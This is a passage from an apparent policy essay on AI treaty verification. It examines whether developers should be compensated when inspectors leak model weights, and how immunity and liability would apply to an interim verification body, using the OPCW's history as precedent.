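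The developer then has a reason to protect its weights during inspections, and the body to guard what it takes away. The developer's government still pays most of the cost. Other members might agree to pay their share if they wanted inspectors inside the leading AI companies badly enough.

### The case for paying nothing

There is a reasonable argument for having the developer bear the loss. It knows best what its weights are worth, and it can often prevent a leak most cheaply, for instance by keeping the weights on its own machines and letting inspectors run only agreed tests. A developer that expected full compensation might be less careful.

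The largest developers can also afford the loss. A billion dollars would cover about nine days of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should cover such a company's losses if an inspector leaks its weights, when nobody does so if an employee leaks them. They might prefer to spend the money on preventing leaks, which would protect the public too.

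This argument is fairly strong for a rich developer whose weights never leave its own site. It is much weaker if the treaty forces the developer to hand over a copy, because the developer then can't control how well the inspectors guard that copy. A leak could bankrupt a small developer with one valuable model. People whose personal data leaks with the model did not agree to the inspection and could not have prevented the loss.

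Not compensating developers for leaks could also make inspections worse. A developer that bears the whole risk has good reason to reveal as little as possible, and its government may support it. Drug companies behaved in much this way when governments were negotiating inspections of biological laboratories. Compensation might be worth the cost if it persuaded developers to allow better access, even when they could afford the loss themselves.

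### Before the treaty takes effect

An AI verification body might start work before its treaty is in force, when most of these rules would not yet apply. The OPCW's predecessor, the Preparatory Commission, was in this position. States set it up by a resolution in Paris in January 1993, when they signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty took effect only on 29 April 1997, 180 days after Hungary became the 65th state to ratify it.

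During those four years the Preparatory Commission could not rely on the immunity the Convention later gave the OPCW. Dojas notes that the Paris Resolution and its annexes contained the privileges and immunities the Netherlands and the city of The Hague recognised. The OPCW's headquarters agreement took effect on 7 June 1997, so for more than five weeks the new organisation depended on the Convention's general wording.

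The immunity of an interim AI body's inspectors would likewise depend on its founding resolution and the law of the state where it had its headquarters. If it were based in Geneva, Swiss law might protect its inspectors there, but it would not protect one who copied a model's weights in California. He would need immunity under American law, and the President can limit or withdraw the immunity that international organisations receive under America's 1945 Act. Without immunity, he could be prosecuted and sued like any other visitor.

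The UN Security Council can fill the gap. In September 2013, 17 days before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect for Syria, the Council decided that OPCW personnel there would have the immunities in the Convention's Verification Annex. Doing the same for AI would require both the United States and China to agree, since each has a veto.

An interim body would also lack a liability exclusion unless the law of its headquarters state provided one. In 1995 an expert group of the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW recommended applying the draft Policy on Confidentiality to the Commission's own work, but the liability exclusion in paragraph 22 was part of a treaty not yet in force. A founding resolution could declare that an interim AI body was not liable for leaks, but a developer could argue that a decision among governments did not remove its own rights under national law.

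The developer might therefore have a better legal claim against the interim body than against the permanent one, as long as immunity did not block it, but would be less likely to collect the money. A temporary organisation would probably have a small budget and few assets. If it was not a separate legal person, the developer might have to work out which participating governments to sue.

The developer's greatest advantage at this stage is that it can refuse to take part, unless national law already requires it to admit inspectors. The owner of a chemical plant has to accept the OPCW's terms, but a developer that volunteers for early inspections can demand a contract first. It could ask for arbitration, an agreed value for the weights, proof of insurance and a promise to waive immunity if an inspector steals the weights.

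The contract should also cover what happens when the permanent body takes over from the interim one. Suppose an inspector copies the weights in 2029, the treaty takes effect in 2030 and the leak comes to light in 2031. By then the interim body may no longer exist, and the permanent one could argue that it never promised the developer anything. The founding resolution could prevent this by requiring the new organisation to take over the old one's debts along with its files.
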